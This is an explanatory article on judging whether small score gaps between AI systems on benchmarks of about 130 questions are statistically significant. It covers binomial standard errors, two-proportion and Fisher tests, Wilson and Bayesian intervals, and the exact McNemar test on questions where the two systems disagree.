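# Statistical significance of small score gaps on multiple-choice tests of about 130 questions

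## What a score on 130 questions measures

Developers and researchers compare AI systems largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A program marks each system's answers, and the percentage right is the system's score. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question has a short list of options, often four, one of which is correct. Rankings order the systems by score, even when neighbours differ by only a few percentage points. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, but many have between 100 and 200, and on a set that small a gap of a few points can easily be luck. Significance tests judge whether luck is a believable explanation, but benchmark builders seldom run them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical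 tests to compare results.

If system A answers 98 of 130 questions correctly and system B answers 93, their scores are 75.4% and 71.5%, a gap of 3.8 points, or five questions. Each question is worth 1/130 of the total, or 0.77 points, so no score between 75.4% and 76.2% is possible, and the decimal places make the measurement look finer than it is. If A had missed three more questions and B had got two more right, the systems would have tied.

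### The binomial model

Someone choosing between A and B usually wants to know how the two would do on other questions like the 130 in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. A system's true accuracy, written p, is the share of that whole population it would get right. The true difference between two systems is the difference between their true accuracies, and the observed gap is an estimate of it.

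If the draw is random and the questions are unrelated to one another, each question is like a toss of a weighted coin: the system gets it right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The number right out of n questions then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k right answers is

P(k right) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n questions are the right ones. The mean is np. For the variance, score a single question 1 if right and 0 if wrong. That score has variance p(1 − p), and variances of independent scores add up, so the number right has variance np(1 − p).

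For p = 0.75 and n = 130, the mean is 97.5 right answers, the variance is 24.4, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a measure of typical spread) is 4.9 questions. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 75% is most likely to get 98 right, but it gets that score only about 8% of the time. Even if its ability doesn't change, its score varies widely, falling between 88 and 107 about 19 times in 20.

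Dividing by n turns the count into a score, and the standard deviation of the score has its own name, the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so in practice the observed score stands in for it. For system A that gives √(0.754 × 0.246 / 130) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. For B it is 4.0 points. (That A's standard error and the gap between A and B both round to 3.8 is a coincidence. One is the expected wobble in a single score, and the other is the distance between two scores.)

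UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page of results from December 2025, reports scores of 65.2%, 71.7% and 92.9% for three systems on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Their standard errors of 3.4, 3.2 and 1.8 points match the formula. The last error is smaller because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Adding questions also reduces the standard error, but slowly. Because n is under a square root, halving A's standard error would take 520 questions.

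This reasoning assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which they rarely are. Bean and colleagues describe benchmark questions as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied solely on random sampling. Another 12.3% used only readily available datasets. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, and students gathered its questions by hand from free online sources (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*).

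AIME, an example from Bean and colleagues, is a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them would not predict how well a system handles larger numbers. A standard error computed on AIME problems estimates how much the score would vary across different sets of AIME-like problems. It does not include the mismatch between AIME-like problems and the mathematics the reader has in mind, and adding more AIME problems would not reduce that mismatch.

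### Two sources of chance

A score depends partly on chance, both in which questions were chosen and in how the system answers them. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Let x be a system's chance of getting one particular question right. It differs from question to question, and its average over the population is p. The variance of a single marked answer then splits exactly in two:

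p(1 − p) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this system. E[x(1 − x)] is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question.

Two imaginary versions of system A, both with a true accuracy of 75%, show how much the mixture can vary. A consistent version always gets the same three quarters of the question population right and misses the rest, so its score on the same 130 questions never changes. An erratic version has a 75% chance of getting each question right, so its score on the same 130 questions varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.9 questions. When each run uses a fresh set of 130 questions, both versions' scores have the same standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

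The formula √(p(1 − p)/n), applied to one run, already includes variation from both the choice of questions and the model's changing answers between runs, so adding an allowance for run-to-run variation would count it twice. The opposite mistake, which is probably more tempting, is to rerun the same questions several times and treat the spread of scores as the whole uncertainty. That spread is zero for a model that always gives the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the choice of questions alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of two is not unusual.

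The relative sizes of run-to-run error and error from the choice of questions vary between benchmarks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, reports a standard deviation between runs of 0.08 on its scoring scale and a standard error of 0.15 from the choice of questions. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17, only slightly more than the error from the choice of questions alone. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the variance after averaging three runs per task, which reduces the variation between runs.

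Which of these uncertainties matters depends on the claim. "A got 98 of these 130 questions right and B got 93" is a record of what happened, so it needs no significance test. If the claim is that A does better than B on these 130 questions whenever someone runs them, only the variation between answers matters. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only aim is to know that list. If the claim is that A is better at this kind of question, both uncertainties matter.

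NIST, the US standards institute, names the last two quantities in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because treating the set as fixed removes the luck of which questions were chosen. Most people who quote a benchmark score mean something like generalized accuracy, and the tests for A and B below target it.

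### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A significance test starts by assuming the null hypothesis, which is the claim the test is meant to discredit. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B would score the same over the whole population of questions, and that A's five-question lead came from luck.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For A and B, it is the probability that two systems with no true difference would finish five or more questions apart, in either direction. Counting both directions makes the test two-sided, which is the right choice when nobody knew beforehand which system would lead. The calculation depends on whether every individual answer is available or only the two totals.

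A small p-value means that luck alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Researchers should choose the cutoff, called the significance level, before looking at the results. By convention it is nearly always 0.05. Among pairs of systems with no true difference, a valid test at that level will produce a significant result for at most about one pair in twenty.

That limits false alarms, but a test can also miss a difference that exists. Suppose A is 3.8 points better than B over the whole population. A would lead by ten points on some sets of 130 questions, tie with B on others, and trail B on others. The power of the test is the probability that this true difference will produce a significant result. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Power is always stated for a true difference of a specific size, because larger differences are easier to detect.

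A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a system's true accuracy. The simplest 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which for system A means from about 68% to about 83% (better formulas exist for small sets). The 95% describes the method: if someone drew many sets of 130 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. People often misread it as a 95% chance that A's true accuracy lies between 68% and 83%, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

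### Why the two scores are paired

A and B answered the same 130 questions, which changes the statistics quite a lot. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that one student knows more.

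Statisticians call such data paired because each of A's answers can be matched with B's answer to the same question. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, notes that comparing two systems question by question removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. A hard question tends to lower both scores without changing the gap between them.

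The benefit is larger when the two systems tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together. If A and B had taken separate sets of 130 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.8² + 4.0²), or about 5.5 points. With shared questions and a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 3.9 points. This is close to Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of many pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired gap is often about as large as that of one score.

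Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the variation between repeated answers typically outweighs the variation from the choice of questions. The *L2-Bench* figure differs because it describes one system's score, where differences in question difficulty don't cancel out.

The totals alone do not show how much A and B agree. If B's 93 right answers all fall among A's 98, the two systems differ on just five questions. At the other extreme, they can share only 61 right answers, with A alone getting 37 right and B alone getting 32, so that they differ on 69 questions. Both patterns produce 98 against 93, but they are very different evidence, so the paired test uses the answers to each question.

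### Why so many sets are this small

Cost is one reason benchmarks can be small. Bowyer and colleagues describe a shift towards specialised benchmarks with very reliable answers, which need experts to write or check every item. Their examples include CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and experienced attorneys, whose work was valued at an estimated $2 million, and FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians produced around 300 problems.

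Experts are also hard to replace with material copied from the internet, because the systems may have seen it in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an early test set, had to be hand-written for this reason. The models had trained on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to problems from many sources. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports results on BIOBench, a recent company-built set of 150 hard biology questions that specialists reviewed one by one.

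The other reason is that people often report large benchmarks by subject, which turns them into small ones. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions but guarantees only at least 100 per subject, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that this is longer than most exams for people. According to the subject counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), 31 of the 57 subjects have fewer than 200 questions. A claim based on MMLU that one system beats another at anatomy relies on 135 questions.

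| Test set | Questions | Worth of one question | Standard error at 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, formal logic | 126 | 0.79 points | 3.9 points |
| MMLU, human sexuality | 131 | 0.76 points | 3.8 points |
| MMLU, anatomy | 135 | 0.74 points | 3.7 points |
| BIOBench | 150 | 0.67 points | 3.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 points | 3.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.51 points | 3.1 points |

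HumanEval requires working code instead of a choice between options, but a program marks each answer right or wrong, so the binomial model also applies.

Exams written for people are another source of small question sets. *Performance of Large Language Models* compares three systems on the 110 questions of Japan's national examination for public health nurses. GPT-4o got 94 right, Claude Opus 4 got 101 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 102. The study found no significant difference between any two of them, even though the highest and lowest scores are eight questions apart. That is about 7 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between A and B.

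## Tests that use only the total scores

Developers usually publish a benchmark score without the individual answers. Someone comparing A's 98 with B's 93 knows how many questions each system got right, but not which ones. The totals are enough to test whether a system beats random guessing and to make a rough comparison of two systems. A common mistake in such comparisons is to treat the other system's published score as if it had no error.

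### Better than guessing

A system that picks at random among four options gets each question right with probability 0.25. On 130 questions it averages 32.5 right, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The one-sample exact binomial test shows whether a higher total could plausibly come from such guessing. If p₀ is the probability of a right answer under the null hypothesis (here 0.25), the p-value of k right answers is the probability of getting k or more:

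P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) · p₀^j · (1 − p₀)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

For k = 42, the first terms are 0.0130 for exactly 42 right, 0.0089 for 43 and 0.0058 for 44. The terms shrink quickly, and their sum is 0.037. For k = 41, the sum has one more term, 0.0184, which brings it to 0.055. So a system needs at least 42 right answers, or 32.3%, to beat guessing at the 0.05 level.

The test is exact because it adds up binomial probabilities directly instead of using a normal approximation. For 41 right, the simplest normal approximation gives 0.043, which would count as significant, but the exact probability is above 0.05. No total has a tail probability of exactly 0.05, so a guessing system passes only 3.7% of the time. The test is therefore conservative, meaning that its real false-positive rate is below the stated one.

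This version is one-sided because it counts only high totals. It suits the question of whether a system beats guessing, provided the analyst chose it before seeing the score. A two-sided version also counts low totals. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives only a rough answer when p₀ isn't one half, because the distribution is lopsided. The usual method adds up the probabilities of all totals that are no more likely than the observed one. For 42 right, this includes every total of 23 or fewer and raises the p-value to 0.068, so the two-sided test needs 43 right (p = 0.042). A total of 22 or fewer is significantly worse than guessing, which usually indicates a fault such as a misaligned answer key.

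The value 0.25 is also worth checking, because a system that always answers C will pass the one-sided test if C is the correct option on 42 of the 130 questions. Randomly shuffling the options before the run removes any systematic advantage from favouring one letter.

This test is hardly needed for A and B, because the probability of guessing 93 or more answers right is about 1 in 10²⁸. The test is more useful for weak systems, or for questions so hard that even strong systems score in the thirties.

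### Treating a published score as fixed

The same formula works for any fixed p₀, such as the pass mark of an exam. It can mislead when p₀ is another system's score, which is not fixed. For example, if B scored 71.5%, an analyst might set p₀ to 0.715 and test A's 98 right answers against it. The two-sided p-value is 0.38, so the gap is not called significant here. But A would count as significantly better with 104 or more right answers, and 104 is a lead of only 11 questions.

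That bar is too low, because B's 71.5% is itself an estimate with a standard error of 4.0 points. Suppose A and B have the same true accuracy, and B's score came from a separate set of 130 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about s, and the gap between them has a standard error of √2 · s. The one-sample test calls the gap significant when it exceeds 1.96s, which is only 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors of the gap. Luck alone produces a gap that large about 17% of the time, more than three times the nominal 5%. (The exact binomial test is a little conservative at this size, so its rate is nearer 15%.)

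Enlarging both test sets equally doesn't lower the false-positive rate, because the rate depends on their relative sizes. It is still 17% if both have 13,000 questions. It falls to about 8% if the published score comes from a set four times as large as the new one, and to about 6% if the set is ten times as large.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare patients on a new treatment with records of earlier patients. *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* examines a test that assumes the earlier group's survival curve is known exactly. In the paper's simulations, the test gave false positives more often than intended, and the excess was largest when the earlier group was small compared with the new one. In most settings, enlarging both groups reduced the excess slightly but did not remove it.

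Eichler, Bloechl‐Daum and colleagues (2016), in *Threshold‐crossing*, propose a safeguard for drug trials that have no control group. Before the trial begins, researchers would use past data to estimate the outcome without the drug, then set the threshold for success some distance above that estimate. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed effects. Benchmark analysts have an easier remedy because they can calculate a published score's standard error from the score and the number of questions, then include that error in the test.

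The fixed-baseline error is smaller when both systems answered the same questions, because the gap then varies less. If the two systems' question scores have correlation r, the standard error of the gap is s√(2(1 − r)), and the cutoff of 1.96s equals 1.96/√(2(1 − r)) standard errors of the gap. The false-positive rates follow from that:

| Correlation between question scores | Cutoff, in standard errors of the gap | False-positive rate |
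|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate sets) | 1.39 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 2.53 | 1% |

The fixed-baseline test makes two mistakes that cancel when the correlation between the models' question scores is 0.5. It ignores B's error, which makes it too lenient, and it ignores the shared questions, which makes it too strict. Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models, so the test's false positive rate may often be lower than 17%. But any cancellation is a coincidence, and nobody can check the correlation for a particular pair of models without their individual answers.

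### Comparing two totals

The two-proportion z-test gives both scores an error. It pools the two systems' answers to estimate the single accuracy they would share under the null hypothesis, written p̄, and divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (score of A − score of B) / √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

Here p̄ is 191/260, or 73.5%. The standard error is 5.5 points, so z = 3.8/5.5 = 0.70 and the two-sided p-value is 0.48. Two equally good systems taking separate sets of 130 questions would score at least this far apart about half the time.

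Miller describes a close variant that skips the pooling and combines the two systems' own standard errors. It also gives 0.70 here. A reader can apply it to two published reports if each gives a score and a standard error, even if the systems answered different random subsets of a benchmark.

Fisher's exact test does not use the normal curve. It holds the totals fixed at 191 right answers and 69 wrong ones. The p-value is the probability that dividing all 260 answers at random into two groups of 130 would split the right answers at least as unevenly as 98 to 93. For A and B it is 0.57.

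The table compares these tests with the faulty fixed-baseline test, keeping B at 93 and raising A's total.

| A's total | Gap | B's score treated as fixed | z-test | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.8 points | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 104 | 8.5 points | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 107 | 10.8 points | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.055 |

With B at 93, the z-test first reaches significance when A gets 107 right, a lead of 14 questions. So near 75% accuracy, a gap between two totals on tests of this size must be about 11 percentage points to be significant, nearly three times the actual gap between A and B. The required gap is about 12 points near 50% accuracy and about 7 near 90%, where scores vary less.

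To reach significance, Fisher's test needs a gap one question larger than the z-test does. It guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but the actual rate can be well below that, and Bowyer and colleagues judge the test overly conservative, especially on small sets. To explain why, they cite the statistician Patricia Altham, who showed in 1969 that the test matches a Bayesian analysis with an odd starting assumption, in effect that one system is perfect and the other hopeless. The data must outweigh that assumption before the analysis can favor the other system.

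Both tests also assume that the two totals are independent, which they aren't when the systems answered the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the z-test's nominal 5% false-positive rate drops to about 0.6%. A significant result is therefore more trustworthy than it looks, but the test misses many real differences that a test on the individual answers would detect.

Some readers skip the test and check whether the two systems' error bars overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that this does not show which system is better. Near 75%, each 95% interval extends about 7.4 points either side of its score, so two intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of about 15 points, whereas a gap of 11 points is significant on the z-test. The difference is significant if the intervals don't overlap, but it may also be significant if they overlap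 slightly.

### Intervals for a single score

The simplest 95% interval, which runs from 68.0% to 82.8% for A, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a roughly normal curve. It also calculates the standard error from the observed score, which makes it unreliable near 0% and 100%. A system that gets all 130 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has no width. With 127 right, the interval extends past 100%.

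The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy. It contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving that condition for p gives

( k + z²/2 ) / ( n + z² ) ± z/( n + z² ) × √( n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 )

where k is the number right, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96. Since z² is close to 4, the centre is almost what the score would be if the system had answered four more questions and got two of them right. For A that moves the centre from 75.4% to 74.7%, and the interval is 67.3% to 82.0%.

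The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from the exact binomial test. Its lower end is the accuracy at which the probability of 98 or more right answers is 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which the probability of 98 or fewer is 2.5%. For A, these are 67.1% and 82.5%. The interval's coverage, meaning the share of such intervals that contain the true accuracy, is never below 95% and is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

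A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the accuracy before seeing any answers. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After k right answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which covers values from 0 to 1. For A it is Beta(99, 33), and its middle 95% runs from 67.3% to 82.0%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that A's accuracy lies in that range, an interpretation that a confidence interval does not allow.

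| Method | 98 of 130 right (75.4%) | 127 of 130 right (97.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.0% to 82.8% | 95.1% to 100.3% |
| Wilson | 67.3% to 82.0% | 93.4% to 99.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 67.1% to 82.5% | 93.4% to 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 67.3% to 82.0% | 93.5% to 99.2% |

The choice of method moves either end of A's interval by less than a point. For the system with 127 right answers, the normal interval starts more than a point and a half too high and ends above 100%.

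### Whether the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal formula as the standard way to calculate error bars for benchmark scores, arguing that the central limit theorem applies whenever scores have finite variance and there are many questions. The recommendation doesn't include a minimum number of questions, but one of Miller's worked examples applies the formula to hypothetical scores on HumanEval's 164 problems. Miller considers the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the answers thousands of times, unnecessary in ordinary cases.

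Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated test sets. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers.

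At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on the smallest sets, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and advise against the normal formula for sets with fewer than a few hundred questions.

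The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, including those close to 0 and 100%, where the normal interval is least accurate. For 130 questions and a true accuracy of 75%, adding up the binomial probabilities gives a coverage of 95.4% for the normal interval and 95.8% for Wilson. When the true accuracy is 95%, the normal interval's coverage drops to 88.9%, while Wilson's is 96.0%. So Miller's formula works well for systems like A and B, but Bowyer and colleagues are right to distrust it for a system that gets nearly every question right. Such systems are common, since strong models now score above 90% on many benchmarks.

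Arawjo found a similar pattern in newer simulations. At 100 questions, normal intervals had 91.3% coverage on synthetic data, in which seven of the twelve true accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%. Coverage was 94.9% on samples from real benchmark results, where Arawjo treated accuracy on the full benchmark as the true accuracy. Wilson intervals had 94.6% coverage on the synthetic data and 96.2% on the real data. With 15 questions, the normal interval's coverage on synthetic data fell to 69.1%. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions.

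*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the normal and Wilson intervals differ little when the score is not close to 0% or 100%. In an example with 300 texts, the normal interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%.

Bowyer and colleagues concede that the normal formula is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in general how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take only a line or two of code and do no worse on large sets. That seems right for a single score, where using the Wilson interval takes no extra work. An advantage of Miller's approach is that the same formula extends easily to fractional scores, whereas Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are built for answers that are either right or wrong.

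A weakness of the Bayesian method is its dependence on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested a uniform prior when the true accuracies cluster in a narrow range, such as around 83%. The intervals were too wide on very small question sets, but the problem shrank quickly as questions were added. An analyst could get tighter intervals by using a narrower prior, but would risk building a mistaken belief into the result.

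To compare two totals, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing thousands of random values from each system's Beta distribution and computing the differences. For A and B, the middle 95% of the differences runs from about −7 to +14 points, and A scores higher in about 76% of the draws. The 76% is easier to explain to a colleague than a p-value of 0.48, but it carries almost the same information, since the one-sided p-value is 0.24. This method also treats the two totals as independent, so, like the z-test, it doesn't use the fact that both systems answered the same questions.

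## The exact test on questions where two systems differ

Someone who has both systems' individual answers can sort the 130 questions into four groups. Suppose A and B compare like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 83 | 15 | 98 |
| A wrong | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 93 | 37 | 130 |

The totals are still 98 and 93, and the correlation between the two systems' question scores is 0.51, near the middle of the range that Anthropic reported for leading models. The systems differ on 25 questions, 15 that only A got right and 10 that only B got right. The exact McNemar test uses only these discordant questions. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) presented two formulas for judging such paired differences. The exact test judges them with binomial probabilities.

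### Why only the disagreements count

A's total is 83 + 15 and B's is 83 + 10. The 83 questions that both answered correctly cancel in the subtraction, and the 22 that both missed add nothing to either total, so the gap is 15 − 10 = 5 questions.

The same cancellation happens in the whole population of questions. Let a be the share of that population that only A gets right, and b the share that only B gets right. The true difference between the systems is a − b, so the null hypothesis of no true difference is a = b. A discordant question is then equally likely to favour either system, like the toss of a fair coin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which compares ways of getting language models to write automated workflows, describes the test this way.

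The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same binomial distribution from random assignment in a matched-pairs experiment, where one member of each pair is randomly chosen for treatment. If the treatment does nothing, the number of discordant pairs is fixed, and only the random assignment decides whether the treated or untreated member of each has the better outcome. When comparing AI systems, nobody assigns right answers to A or B at random, so the randomness usually comes from the draw of questions. The test therefore relies on the assumptions of the binomial model, including that the questions are unrelated.

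*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) treats the questions as a random sample, while *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses test scenarios written by hand and limits its p-values to that set. The coin-toss argument can still work for a fixed set if the systems' answers vary between runs, but it needs a stricter null hypothesis, that both systems have the same chance of answering each question correctly. If A is better on some questions and B on others, but their average chances are equal, A's lead over B varies less than coin tosses would imply, so the test is too cautious.

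To get the p-value, let m be the number of discordant questions and s the number won by the system that won fewer of them. Then

p = 2 × Σ C(m, j) · (1/2)^m, summed from j = 0 to j = s

An even split has a p-value of 1. For A and B, m is 25 and s is 10. Of the 33,554,432 equally likely sequences of 25 coin tosses, 7,119,516 have ten heads or fewer, a probability of 0.212. Doubling this to count leads in both directions gives p = 0.42. So two equally good systems that differ on 25 questions will have scores at least five questions apart about 42% of the time.

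The calculation takes one line of code. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, uses the binomtest function in the Python library SciPy. The R package *exact2x2*, available on R-universe, also gives a confidence interval that matches the test. The interval for A's share of the discordant questions runs from 39% to 79%, which includes 50% because the p-value is above 0.05.

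The p-value would be different if the same totals came from a different pattern of answers:

| Only A right | Only B right | Discordant questions | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 | 0.42 |
| 37 | 32 | 69 | 0.63 |

In every row, A has 98 right and B has 93. A lead of five is fairly surprising if the systems differ on only five questions, but ordinary if they differ on 69.

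The exact test uses only the 25 questions on which the two systems differ and ignores the other 105. Those 105 affect the size of the gap, because the five-question lead is divided by all 130, but they don't help to show which system is better. If the same 15–10 split had come from a benchmark of 13,000 questions, the gap would be only 0.04 percentage points, but the p-value would still be 0.42.

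### The six-question floor

The strongest possible result is one in which every discordant question favours the same system. The sum in the formula then has a single term, and the p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

If one system wins every discordant question, the two-sided p-value is 0.125 with four such questions, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. The test therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant questions. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) state in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that on n shared questions, no observed gap smaller than 6/n can be significant. They credit the result to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor.

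On 130 questions the floor is 6/130, or 4.6 points. The gap between A and B is 3.8 points, so it can never be significant on this test. Even the most favourable pattern, in which A wins all five discordant questions, has a p-value of 0.0625. The floor is handy because it needs only the totals. A reader who sees 98 against 93 in a published table can rule out a significant result without asking for the individual answers. (This assumes right-or-wrong scoring. Partial credit allows smaller steps.)

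Srinivasan and Menzies calculated the floor for seven benchmarks of AI agents, using the number of tasks shared by all the runs they compared. It is 2.0 points for USACO, a set of 307 programming problems, and 3.6 points for GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants. For a 48-task version of SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, it is 12.5 points. AssistantBench, with 33 tasks, has the highest floor, at 18.2 points. The best and worst of its 32 runs are 15.2 points apart, so no two of them could differ significantly.

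A gap of six questions is the best case, and it is only enough if the weaker system wins no discordant question at all. A 7–1 split is also a lead of six, but its p-value is 0.070. As the number of discordant questions grows, so does the lead that luck can produce:

| Discordant questions | Smallest significant gap | In points on 130 questions | Split | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 questions | 4.6 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
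| 10 | 8 questions | 6.2 | 9–1 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 9 questions | 6.9 | 12–3 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 10 questions | 7.7 | 15–5 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 11 questions | 8.5 | 18–7 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 12 questions | 9.2 | 21–9 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 14 questions | 10.8 | 27–13 | 0.038 |

With 25 discordant questions, as in the example, A would need a lead of 11, more than twice the lead it has. The z-test on the totals requires a lead of 14 when B has 93 right, and the paired test also requires 14 when there are 40 discordant questions. Using the individual answers therefore lowers the required lead substantially only when the systems agree on most questions, as similar models usually do.

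Siu and colleagues published the same cutoffs for their benchmark, which checks whether AI agents carry out requests they have permission for and refuse the others. The benchmark's 135 pairs of scenarios fall into three groups of 45, and each test covers one group. In one comparison, listing the session's permissions in the prompt led Gemini 3.1 Pro to complete four authorized requests it had previously failed, and it didn't fail any it had previously completed. This raised its success rate by 8.9 points, but the p-value was 0.125. With only four changes, no result could have been significant. Siu and colleagues mark such comparisons as statistically uninformative, which seems better than reporting them as evidence of no effect.

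### Why the exact test is conservative

Like the test against guessing, the exact McNemar test has a p-value that changes in jumps. With 25 discordant questions, a 17–8 split gives a p-value of 0.108 and an 18–7 split gives 0.043. Moving one question from one side to the other changes the lead by two, so no p-value between these is possible. An analyst who wants a false-positive rate of 5% has to accept 4.3%, because the next possible rate is 10.8%.

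The loss is larger at other counts. With 24 discordant questions, a 17–7 split is not quite significant, with a p-value of 0.064. The first significant split is 18–6, with a p-value of 0.023, so the real false-positive rate is 2.3%. With five or fewer discordant questions, the rate is zero.

Nobody knows in advance how many questions will be discordant. On the 130-question test, two equally good systems with the same discordance rate as A and B (25/130, or 19%) would usually have between 16 and 34. Averaged over the possible numbers of discordant questions, the exact test's false-positive rate is about 3%. Because this is below the allowed 5%, the test will miss some real differences that a less cautious test would detect. Statisticians have proposed several versions of the test with false-positive rates closer to 5%.

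**The mid-p test** subtracts half the probability of the observed split from each tail, so the mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the full probability of that split. A 15–10 split in A's favour has probability 0.097, so the mid-p value for A and B is 0.424 − 0.097 = 0.33.

**The asymptotic test** replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. It divides the lead by the square root of the number of discordant questions:

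z = (only A right − only B right) / √m

For A and B this is 5/√25 = 1, which gives p = 0.32. The denominator, 5 questions, is the standard error of the lead under the null hypothesis. On a 130-question test that is 3.8 points, close to the 3.9 points found earlier for two systems with a correlation of 0.5.

**The continuity-corrected test** subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing, because the lead moves in steps of two. For A and B, z falls to 4/5 = 0.8 and p rises to 0.42, almost the same as the exact value. This version is convenient for rough work without software, because a lead is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96√m + 1. That rule reproduces every cutoff in the table above.

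Some splits change sides depending on the version:

| Version | 5–0 | 15–10 | 17–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.063 | 0.42 | 0.064 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.074 | 0.42 | 0.066 |
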